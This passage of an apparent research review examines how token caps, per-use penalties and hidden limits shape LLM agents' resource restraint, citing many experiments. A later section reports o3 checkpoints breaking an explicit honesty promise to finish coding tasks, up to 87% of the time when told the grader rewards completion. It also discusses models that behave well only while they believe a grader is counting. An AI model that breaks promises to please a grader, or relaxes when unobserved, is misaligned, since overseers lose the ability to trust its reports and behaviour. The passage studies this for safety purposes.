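The earlier example of easy and hard tasks, where the chance of success after $n$ tokens was $1 - e^{-n/k}$, shows how much this matters. The table gives the best policy's token use under three rules. The fixed penalty is 0.000125 per token, the same as Linear-Cost's at a budget of 4,000, but with no limit.

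| Stated budget | Gate, easy and hard | Linear-Cost, easy | Linear-Cost, hard | Fixed price, easy | Fixed price, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 780 | 860 | 990 | 2,940 |
| 4,000 | 4,000 | 990 | 2,940 | 990 | 2,940 |
| 8,000 | 8,000 | 1,190 | 5,020 | 990 | 2,940 |

Under Linear-Cost, raising the budget from 2,000 to 8,000 tokens increases optimal token use by about half on easy tasks and almost sixfold on hard ones. With a fixed penalty per token, optimal use stays the same on both. An agent trained with Linear-Cost that uses more when its budget rises may therefore be responding correctly to a lower penalty per token. Lamb and colleagues did not include a fixed penalty, so their results can't show whether one would produce steadier restraint.

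*Translate-R1* (2026) includes a "flat penalty" for an agent that can call a translation tool. This penalty subtracts the same amount for every call, whether or not the agent succeeds. According to the paper, the problem is that it discourages calls just as strongly in languages where the agent needs the tool as in those where it doesn't. The paper's alternative penalizes calls only once enough attempts at the same task have succeeded without the tool. This avoids penalizing help that the agent needs, but useless calls on hard tasks can also go unpenalized.

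### Search agents that left most of their allowance unused

*One Policy, Any Budget* tests more closely whether a penalty adds anything to a hard cap. Its search agent, AnySearch, was allowed between one and five searches during training and earned an extra reward for leaving searches unused. A control agent had the same training without the extra reward. Neither could search again once its allowance ran out.

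The comparison used 2Wiki, a set of questions that require linking facts from different Wikipedia articles, with five searches allowed. The control answered 34.8% of questions correctly and averaged about 1.5 searches per question, while AnySearch answered 37.5% correctly and averaged about 1.1. The search averages are accuracy divided by the number of correct answers per search, both taken from *One Policy, Any Budget*.

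The control agent had a hard cap and no penalty for searching, yet it left more than two thirds of its searches unused. Rewarding the agent for searching less reduced use by almost another 30% without lowering accuracy. AnySearch, the agent trained with this reward, missed 77 questions that the control got right. It could have stopped searching too soon on at most 41 of them, or 0.33% of the test, because it had no searches left on the others. It correctly answered 417 questions that the control missed.

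A larger allowance didn't lead AnySearch to search more. On HotpotQA, another set of questions that combine facts, the same calculation gives about 1.3 searches with four allowed and 1.1 with six for the version built on Qwen2.5-7B, even though the reward for saving one search shrinks as the budget grows. The paper says that AnySearch searches more deeply when it has a larger budget, citing one case where it used four of six searches and another where it used two of three. But the two cases involve different questions, and one may have been harder.

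A broader comparison also found little sign that agents use every turn they are allowed. In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained search agents with at most four search turns and no penalty for using them. They tested four training methods in five combinations of model and tool format. With the simplest method, which rewards only the final answer, agents averaged between 1.7 and 2.1 search turns in every combination. Most of the training questions combine two or more facts, so agents may search about twice because the questions require it.

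IGPO, which also rewards each search for making the correct answer more likely, had the highest average, at 2.99 turns. With the same model and format, the simplest method, which rewards only the answer, used 1.72 turns and was slightly more accurate. On a separate sample of questions, IGPO's searches overlapped by 40%, compared with 4% for the simplest method. Rewarding individual searches can therefore lead an agent to search more under the same cap, for little benefit. With another model, IGPO made only one search per question, so the effect isn't consistent.

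These are averages, so some runs could still have used all four turns. Zhao and colleagues also didn't compare different caps in these tests, so the results show only that a hard cap doesn't always lead agents to use everything it allows.

Many training methods still give an agent zero reward for running out of turns. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) uses this rule in a method that trains on a mixture of turn budgets, spaced at intervals of 10% of the full allowance. The agent sees how many turns it has completed and how many remain. As with Trunc, the rule penalizes the agent for running out of turns without success, but not for the turns it uses along the way.

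### Charging according to what the task needs

Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-PO*, set the price of a tool call by estimating how many calls each task requires. Before training, a separate model reduces a successful run to its essential steps, and the number of steps becomes the task's reference budget. The reward for a correct answer is

$$1 + 0.5\tanh(\gamma(1-u))$$

Here $u$ is the number of calls divided by the reference budget, plus penalties for repeated calls and for relevant evidence the agent never found. $\tanh$ is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, so the reward for a correct answer is always between 0.5 and 1.5. The coefficient $\gamma$ sets how quickly the reward falls around the reference budget. With $\gamma = 1$, one more call near that point lowers the reward by about 0.17 on a task that needs three calls and 0.05 on one that needs ten.

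The agents also had a hard cap of 20 calls, but the price does not depend on it, whereas a Linear-Cost price would fall if the cap rose. A "low" or "high" effort tag in the prompt changes $\gamma$, so calls are more expensive at low effort. The table gives success rates and average calls on GAIA, a test of long tasks that require several tools:

| Model size | Before training | Trained, low effort | Trained, high effort |
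|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 27.5%, 8.3 calls | 31.9%, 5.0 calls | 31.9%, 7.6 calls |
| 9 billion | 40.2%, 8.3 calls | 39.8%, 3.4 calls | 43.8%, 4.4 calls |
| 27 billion | 51.3%, 10.7 calls | 57.4%, 5.2 calls | 54.7%, 6.1 calls |

Before training, the 9-billion-parameter agent reached the 20-call cap in 15.6% of its runs. Almost all of those runs ended in a wrong answer, and many had fallen into a loop of repeated calls. After training, the share fell to 1.4% at low effort and 3.4% at high effort. At low effort, this drop accounted for more than half of the calls saved. The agent also made 57.5% fewer calls on 37 questions that it answered correctly in every run both before and after training.

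Stating a call budget in the prompt did not have this effect. The untrained agent made slightly more calls, 8.5 on average, and its success rate fell to 35.4%. However, Ye and colleagues did not train an agent under the 20-call cap without a penalty for calls, so part of the improvement may come from training in general. The penalty also explains only part of the difference between low and high effort. When they trained with the same penalty for both effort tags, the agent still used 4.1 calls at low effort and 4.9 at high effort.

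On some other tests, the agent cut too many calls. The 9-billion-parameter agent's success rate on 2Wiki fell from 75.8% before training to 63.2% after training at low effort. Most of these questions need only a couple of searches, so the agent had few unnecessary calls to cut.

A different efficiency reward, OTC-PO, made the 27-billion-parameter model almost stop calling tools. After 300 training steps, it averaged 0.01 calls per run. OTC-PO compares each run with the correct run in its group that used the fewest calls, so the standard gets stricter as the agent makes fewer calls. CARE-PO keeps its reference budget fixed and adds a successful run from the training data to each group, so the agent still has an example of useful tool calls to learn from. Tool use did not collapse under CARE-PO at any of the three model sizes.

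Agents can also learn to give up when calls aren't penalized. When Lin and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach models to predict how much more budget a task would need, the models learned to declare every task impossible unless they had first been trained on worked examples.

*Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (2026) trains a controller that decides how a model's reasoning should proceed. Answers that go over budget lose reward, and so do wrong answers given well before the budget runs out. The second penalty is meant to keep the controller from quitting early on questions it might still solve. But on a question it can't solve, the controller earns more reward by using up the budget than by stopping early.

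## Whether restraint survives when the limit is raised or removed

Training that makes a model use fewer resources could have taught it any of four things. It could have learned to usually stop after about 1,500 tokens whatever the task, or to stay under limits stated in the prompt. It could have learned to stop when more tokens would add little, but not to limit its use of other resources such as money. Or it could have learned a general tendency to avoid using anything it doesn't need. Only the last two count as restraint, and only the general tendency would ease the worry about systems that acquire too much.

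All four can produce the same token counts during training. They come apart when an experimenter changes one condition at a time:

| Change | Habitual length | Rule about stated limits | Sense that tokens are costly | General disposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the stated limit | Same use | Use may rise with the limit | Same use once the task is done | Same use once the task is done |
| Remove the limit from the prompt | Same use | Saving disappears | Saving remains | Saving remains |
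| Change the task | Same length, suitable or not | Use follows the number | Use follows the task's needs | Use follows the task's needs |
| Change the resource | No saving | Saving only under a stated limit | No saving | Saving |

Removing enforcement tests for a further possibility, that the model saves only when it expects someone to cut it off or charge it.

### A higher cap that the model can't see

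Models often aren't told the token cap at which their output is truncated. A model chooses each token based on what it has read and written so far, so raising a hidden cap changes nothing until an answer passes the old one. An answer that would end after 1,800 tokens ends there whether the cap is 4,000 or 32,000. Raising the cap therefore shows where the model stops on its own and what it does past the point where training always cut it off.

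*LACONIC* tested its models with 32,000 tokens allowed. DeepScaleR, trained with truncation alone at 4,000 tokens, still averaged 6,122 on AIME-24. The pattern was similar for the 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1:

| Training | MATH length | Minerva length | Olympiad length | AIME-24 length | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5,340 | 6,783 | 12,417 | 15,218 | 46.7% |
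| Truncation only | 2,403 | 2,655 | 5,420 | 9,090 | 44.5% |
| Arora and Zanette's charge | 1,909 | 2,018 | 4,799 | 8,801 | 43.6% |
| Hou and colleagues' staged caps | 1,762 | 1,837 | 3,021 | 5,440 | 43.9% |
| Average budget of 1,500 | 1,636 | 1,638 | 3,241 | 5,140 | 44.6% |

On MATH and Minerva, the model trained with truncation alone usually stopped well before 4,000 tokens, as NVIDIA's DLER models did when allowed 32,000. On AIME-24, it often ran past 4,000. Its attempts there averaged 9,090 tokens, so more than one in six must have exceeded 4,000, even if every other attempt used all 4,000.

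Truncation doesn't train a model to stop at lengths beyond the cap, so behavior from earlier training can return there. DeepScaleR had produced many long answers in training because, according to Aggarwal and Welleck, its developers had trained it with a 24,000-token limit.

These results don't show that a penalty on tokens teaches more lasting restraint than a cap. Compared with truncation alone, the penalty shortened answers by a further 21% on MATH and 24% on Minerva, but only 3% on AIME-24. For DeepScaleR, AIME-24 answers were slightly longer with the penalty than with truncation alone. Staged caps produced shorter answers than the penalty on all four tests in the table, with about the same accuracy. The comparison can't settle the question for penalties in general, because it covers only one kind and *LACONIC* doesn't report the length cap used with it.

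### Changing or removing a stated limit

Telling a model that it has a limit can change its behavior regardless of the limit's size. In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) gave Qwen3-14B, an open reasoning model, a prompt that announced a token limit and asked for concise reasoning. They used 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond and 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

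The prompt shortened typical reasoning by 12% to 17%. But raising the announced limit from 512 tokens to 16,384 increased the median length on GPQA Diamond only from about 3,740 to 3,925. Doubling the limit lengthened reasoning by roughly 1% on both tests.

Natural compliance on GPQA Diamond rose from 1.9% at the smallest limit to 99.2% at the largest, even though the model hardly changed its behaviour. The limit had risen past the length the model would have written anyway.

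Carlon and colleagues could identify the announced limit with over 90% accuracy from the model's internal activations at the end of the prompt, so the number did reach the model. Once the reasoning began, their accuracy mostly fell to chance. The model may have stored the number in a form they couldn't detect, but it doesn't seem to have tracked the limit as it worked.

Qwen3-14B is one example of how a model may treat a stated limit without special training on such limits. L1, which was trained to follow a requested length, does so closely in mathematics. But Aggarwal and Welleck put a requested length in every test prompt, so their results don't show what L1 would do without one. It might keep writing answers of middling length, return to the lengths it wrote before training, or stop as soon as it was done.

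*LACONIC* trains models with a length penalty rather than a limit stated in the prompt. Its models still gave shorter answers when tested with a much higher cap, so their brevity can't come from a rule about stated limits. It could come from habit or from a sense that tokens should be used sparingly.

### Better reasoning or an earlier stop

A shorter answer can mean that the model reasons more efficiently or just that it stops sooner. To distinguish between the two, Carlon and colleagues compared reasoning of the same length. They used OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which were trained to have low, medium and high effort settings. None of these settings specifies a length.

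In one experiment, researchers let a low- or medium-effort run finish, cut off a high-effort run on the same question after the same number of tokens, and made both give an answer. The lower-effort answers were 14.5 to 26.3 percentage points more accurate. The comparison gives lower effort an advantage, because the lower-effort run ended on its own while the high-effort run was often interrupted partway through.

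A fixed cut-off at 512 tokens shows more clearly where the lower-effort advantage comes from. Pairs in which only the lower-effort run had finished contributed 3.4 to 15.8 points to the overall difference in accuracy. Pairs in which neither run had finished contributed −1.0 to 3.2 points, with no clear difference in accuracy between the two settings. Lower effort helped mainly because the model finished sooner, and there was little sign that it used each token more effectively.

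Finishing sooner counts as restraint only if the remaining work would have added little. High effort could be more accurate when the model had time to finish, so some of the saving came from skipping useful work. The models were also unreliable at judging when an answer was settled. Between 21% and 36% of the finished lower-effort answers gave the correct option a probability below 1 in 10,000, compared with 0.2% to 12% for high-effort runs cut off at the same length. A model this confident in wrong answers will sometimes stop when it should keep working.

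An instruction can also improve the reasoning itself. When the prompt asked Qwen3-14B to be concise and prioritise an early usable answer, its accuracy on MMLU-Pro at a 512-token cut-off rose from 59.7% to 63.5%, and its median reasoning length fell from 1,083 tokens to 679. Part of the gain came from finishing sooner, but accuracy was also 2.7 points higher in pairs of runs where neither had finished by the cut-off. At a 2,048-token cut-off, the advantage was too small to be clear.

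### New subjects

If training had taught a model only a fixed length for mathematics problems, its saving should disappear or look badly matched to the task in other subjects. *LACONIC* tested models trained on mathematics on three other sets of questions: GPQA (graduate-level science), LSAT (reasoning questions from a law school admission test) and MMLU (general knowledge). All the models in this table started from DeepScaleR:

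| Training | GPQA length | LSAT length | MMLU length | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation only | 2,229 | 3,426 | 719 | 32.3% |
| Staged caps | 1,791 | 3,244 | 611 | 31.4% |
| Average budget | 1,167 | 1,923 | 497 | 31.7% |
| L1-Max | 1,773 | 2,321 | 863 | 31.3% |
| L1-Exact | 1,475 | 1,374 | 766 | 28.3% |

The model trained with an average budget used 44% fewer tokens than the one trained with truncation alone. In mathematics, the saving with a budget of 2,000 tokens was 29%, so the penalty's effect carried over in full. The model wrote almost four times as much on LSAT as on MMLU, which rules out a single habitual length. A habit of rechecking less could explain the pattern just as well as a sense that tokens should be saved.

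The GPQA scores are weak evidence that the models can use fewer tokens without losing accuracy. Guessing gives 25%, and none of the models scored above 29%, so they could have skipped most of their reasoning without losing much. MMLU is more informative because the model trained with an average budget used 31% fewer tokens there than the one trained with truncation alone, and both scored about 43%.

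This table doesn't include a model trained with a penalty that starts at the first token, so we can't tell from it whether that kind of penalty carries over to new subjects better than one that applies only above a budget.

L1-Exact offers a test of whether a habit of filling an allowance carries over beyond mathematics. Aggarwal and Welleck found that it matched requested lengths much less closely in other subjects, missing them by 20% to 40% on average. Accuracy kept rising with the requested length on GPQA and LSAT, but longer reasoning helped less on MMLU.

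*LACONIC* reports that L1-Exact used roughly 4,000 tokens on each mathematics test but only 766 on MMLU. L1-Exact was trained to fill its allowance, but if the prompts requested the same length throughout, it left about four fifths of that allowance unused on the MMLU questions, which needed little reasoning.

The agents that Lamb and colleagues trained on AppWorld also kept an advantage on ASTRA, but the ASTRA prompt still stated a budget. The result is therefore equally consistent with restraint and with a learned rule about stated limits.

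### Other resources

A model would show a general disposition toward restraint if it learned to save one resource and then saved another without further training. The studies that trained models to use fewer tokens or calls measured only the kind of resource they had limited or penalized. Lamb and colleagues, for example, compared agents only on the kind of budget each had been trained on. These experiments therefore provide no evidence that learning to save tokens makes an agent more careful with tool calls, money or permissions.

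A limit on one resource can increase the use of another. In AppWorld, agents with small step budgets made more API calls in each step, as the prompt advised. That is a sensible way to save steps, but an agent that completes a task by using more of an unlimited resource has not learned to avoid unnecessary use in general.

An experiment on whether restraint with tokens transfers to a second resource could be confounded if that resource is tool calls. Making a call takes tokens, so an agent that writes less may also make fewer calls, even if it has learned nothing about calls. A better second resource would take the same number of tokens to request, whatever the amount. For example, an agent that needs one file could request access to that file or to a whole drive, in requests of about the same length.

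The experimenter would train one agent with a penalty for using tokens, another under a cap and a third with rewards only for success, then compare how much access they requested. The prompt should state no limit on access, because otherwise an agent that had only learned to follow stated limits could pass. The agents would also need similar success rates, since an agent can request little access by giving up on the task.

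### Whether a charge should teach a better lesson

The argument for penalizing each unit of resource use is that it gives the agent a reason to use less at every level of use, whereas under a cap all correct answers within the limit earn the same reward.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) offers a way to make this argument precise. It applies the Price equation from evolutionary biology, named after the geneticist George Price, to reinforcement learning. For a small update, the main term can be written as

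$$\Delta \bar{z} \approx \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(A, z)$$

Here $\bar{z}$ is how common a trait is among the model's attempts, $A$ is the advantage and $\eta$ is the step size. A trait becomes more common if the attempts that show it tend to have higher advantages.

The four correct answers in the opening example use 900, 1,500, 3,000 and 3,900 tokens. If the two shorter ones stop once the result is checked and the two longer ones check it again, the per-token penalty makes prompt stopping more common, because the covariance between stopping promptly and the advantage is about 0.47. Under the 4,000-token cap, that covariance is zero.

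The same equation shows why a charge may not teach restraint. The two shorter answers might also have a terser style, or come from reasoning about how to please a grader that counts tokens. Any trait that these two answers share and the other two lack has the same covariance of 0.47, so the charge alone can't select restraint over those other traits.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* found that, in a small simulated policy, traits correlated with reward became more common even though the reward never depended on them directly, while negatively correlated traits became rarer. A trait that appeared in none of the policy's attempts could not increase. Training on token use might therefore fail to produce a general disposition toward restraint because nothing in the model's attempts distinguishes that disposition from writing less.

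Caps can also give a signal below the limit if they vary. Suppose the cap on each attempt is drawn at random between 0 and $M$ tokens and the model isn't told what it is. An answer of $n$ tokens finishes in time with probability $1 - n/M$. If its chance of being correct is $p(n)$, its expected reward is

$$p(n)\left(1 - \frac{n}{M}\right)$$

Each extra token now lowers the expected reward by $p(n)/M$ through the risk of being cut off. The random cap therefore works much like a charge from the first token on. For the easy and hard tasks used earlier, where $p(n) = 1 - e^{-n/k}$, the best lengths are:

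| Rule | Tokens, easy | Tokens, hard |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap of 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Hidden random cap between 0 and 8,000 | 960 | 2,960 |
| Price of 0.000125 per token | 990 | 2,940 |

The random cap has the same average as the fixed cap, but it leads to answers of almost the same length as the length penalty does. Whether the model can see the limit may therefore matter as much as whether the developer uses a cap or a penalty. This comparison assumes the model can control its length exactly. In practice, the random cap would be a noisier signal, because an answer either keeps its whole reward or loses all of it.

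If the prompt states each cap, the model can learn to use more when the cap is high, as Lamb and colleagues' agents generally did with tokens and steps. Adjusting to scarcity is useful, but it could leave the model with little reason to conserve resources when they are plentiful.

A penalty on token use raises a similar problem if the model can tell how high the penalty is. The penalty for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash depended on the effort level in its prompt, and the model wrote much longer answers at high effort, as its developers intended. This also shows that a penalty can teach a model to look for the current penalty level instead of developing a stable sense of when tokens are worth using.

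Mixing charged and free tasks in training would strengthen this lesson. On the easy task, a model that always behaves as if each token carried a charge of 0.00005 uses 1,260 tokens and succeeds 98.5% of the time. A model that saves tokens only when it sees a charge can use 4,000 on the free tasks and succeed almost every time. It scores about 1.5 points higher on those tasks, so training favours it over the model that always saves.

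### Saving only when someone is counting

After training, an agent no longer receives rewards or penalties and its weights stay the same, so it can detect that the penalty for using resources is gone only if something in its context suggests it. Whether its restraint lasts may then depend on what it believes about who is checking its work.

Recent evidence suggests that such beliefs can matter a lot. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They made two copies of each checkpoint and trained each copy on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader, the program that scores the model's work, rewarded finishing tasks by any means, while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

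They then gave both copies a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking an explicit promise of honesty:

| Checkpoint | Broke promise, grader said to reward completion | Broke promise, grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. Across 14 coding evaluations, the checkpoints also sided with the grader more on average as training went on, though the strength of the trend varied. The model's choices changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two parties who weren't graders, so it is less likely that later checkpoints were simply more influenced by any document they read.

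Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. They argue that such a model may behave poorly without oversight, because nothing then ties its behaviour to what its developers want. By the same reasoning, it would use tokens sparingly while it believes a grader counts them and stop doing so when it believes nobody does. This is a prediction, since the o3 experiments didn't measure token use.

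An experimenter could test this with the same method by training a model with a penalty on token use and making two copies. One copy would be given documents claiming that graders penalize long answers, and the other would be given documents claiming that graders ignore length. If both copies used about the same number of tokens on the same tasks, the saving would not depend on beliefs about the grader. The documents shouldn't tell the model to be brief, since it might then save tokens because it was following the instruction.

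Reward-seeking may not arise in every model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the approach with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks. The effect did not replicate. Olmo and o3 differ in many ways, so the result doesn't show which of those differences matter.

Varying the tasks and resources in training might discourage habits tied to any one of them, because such habits would get less reward, but it may also favour reward-seeking.

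*Physics of RL* reaches this hypothesis from a simplified mathematical model in which reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at the start, as long as the training is diverse enough. This is because working out what the grader rewards helps in every environment, while a habit such as writing short proofs helps in only a few. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a way to test such arguments on real models by introducing a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

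Suppose a developer trains an agent on many tasks and penalizes it for using tokens on some, tool calls on others and money on the rest. An agent that had learned to avoid unneeded use in general would do well on all of them. So would an agent that had learned to find out what the grader penalizes and use less of only that. Both would remain restrained when the task or the resource changed, provided that they still expected a penalty. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to convince them that no resource use was being penalized.

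### When a charge is withdrawn during training

Later training can reverse a cut in token use even if the model has no beliefs about graders. One experiment in *LACONIC* roughly illustrates this. The linear penalty made DeepScaleR's answers collapse early in training, and their average length fell below the budget of 1,500 tokens. That lowered the penalty's multiplier, so longer answers could return.

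After 300 steps, the model averaged 3,281 tokens across the mathematics tests, compared with 3,484 under truncation alone and 2,119 under the penalty that applied only above the same budget. The very strong early pressure to shorten answers had left little lasting effect. By contrast, a second model, Qwen-Math-1.5B, fell below 10 tokens on average during training, then recovered to 576, still below its pre-training average of 747. The pressure to shorten answers may still have been active in either run, so neither cleanly tests what happens when it is removed. A clean test would remove it completely, continue training on success alone and record how quickly length grew back.

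Removing a fine doesn't always restore people's earlier behaviour. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied ten childcare centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes collected their children late. Six of the centres introduced a small fine, and late collections there roughly doubled. When those centres dropped the fine about three months later, lateness stayed at the higher level. One explanation is that parents had felt obliged to arrive on time, and the fine turned lateness into something they could buy.

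Unlike the parents, a language model under a token charge has no obligation to lose, and the charge reduces its token use, whereas the fine increased lateness. The comparison is still relevant to whether the model will stay restrained after the charge is removed. The parents had learned that lateness was cheap, and they kept arriving late after the fine ended.
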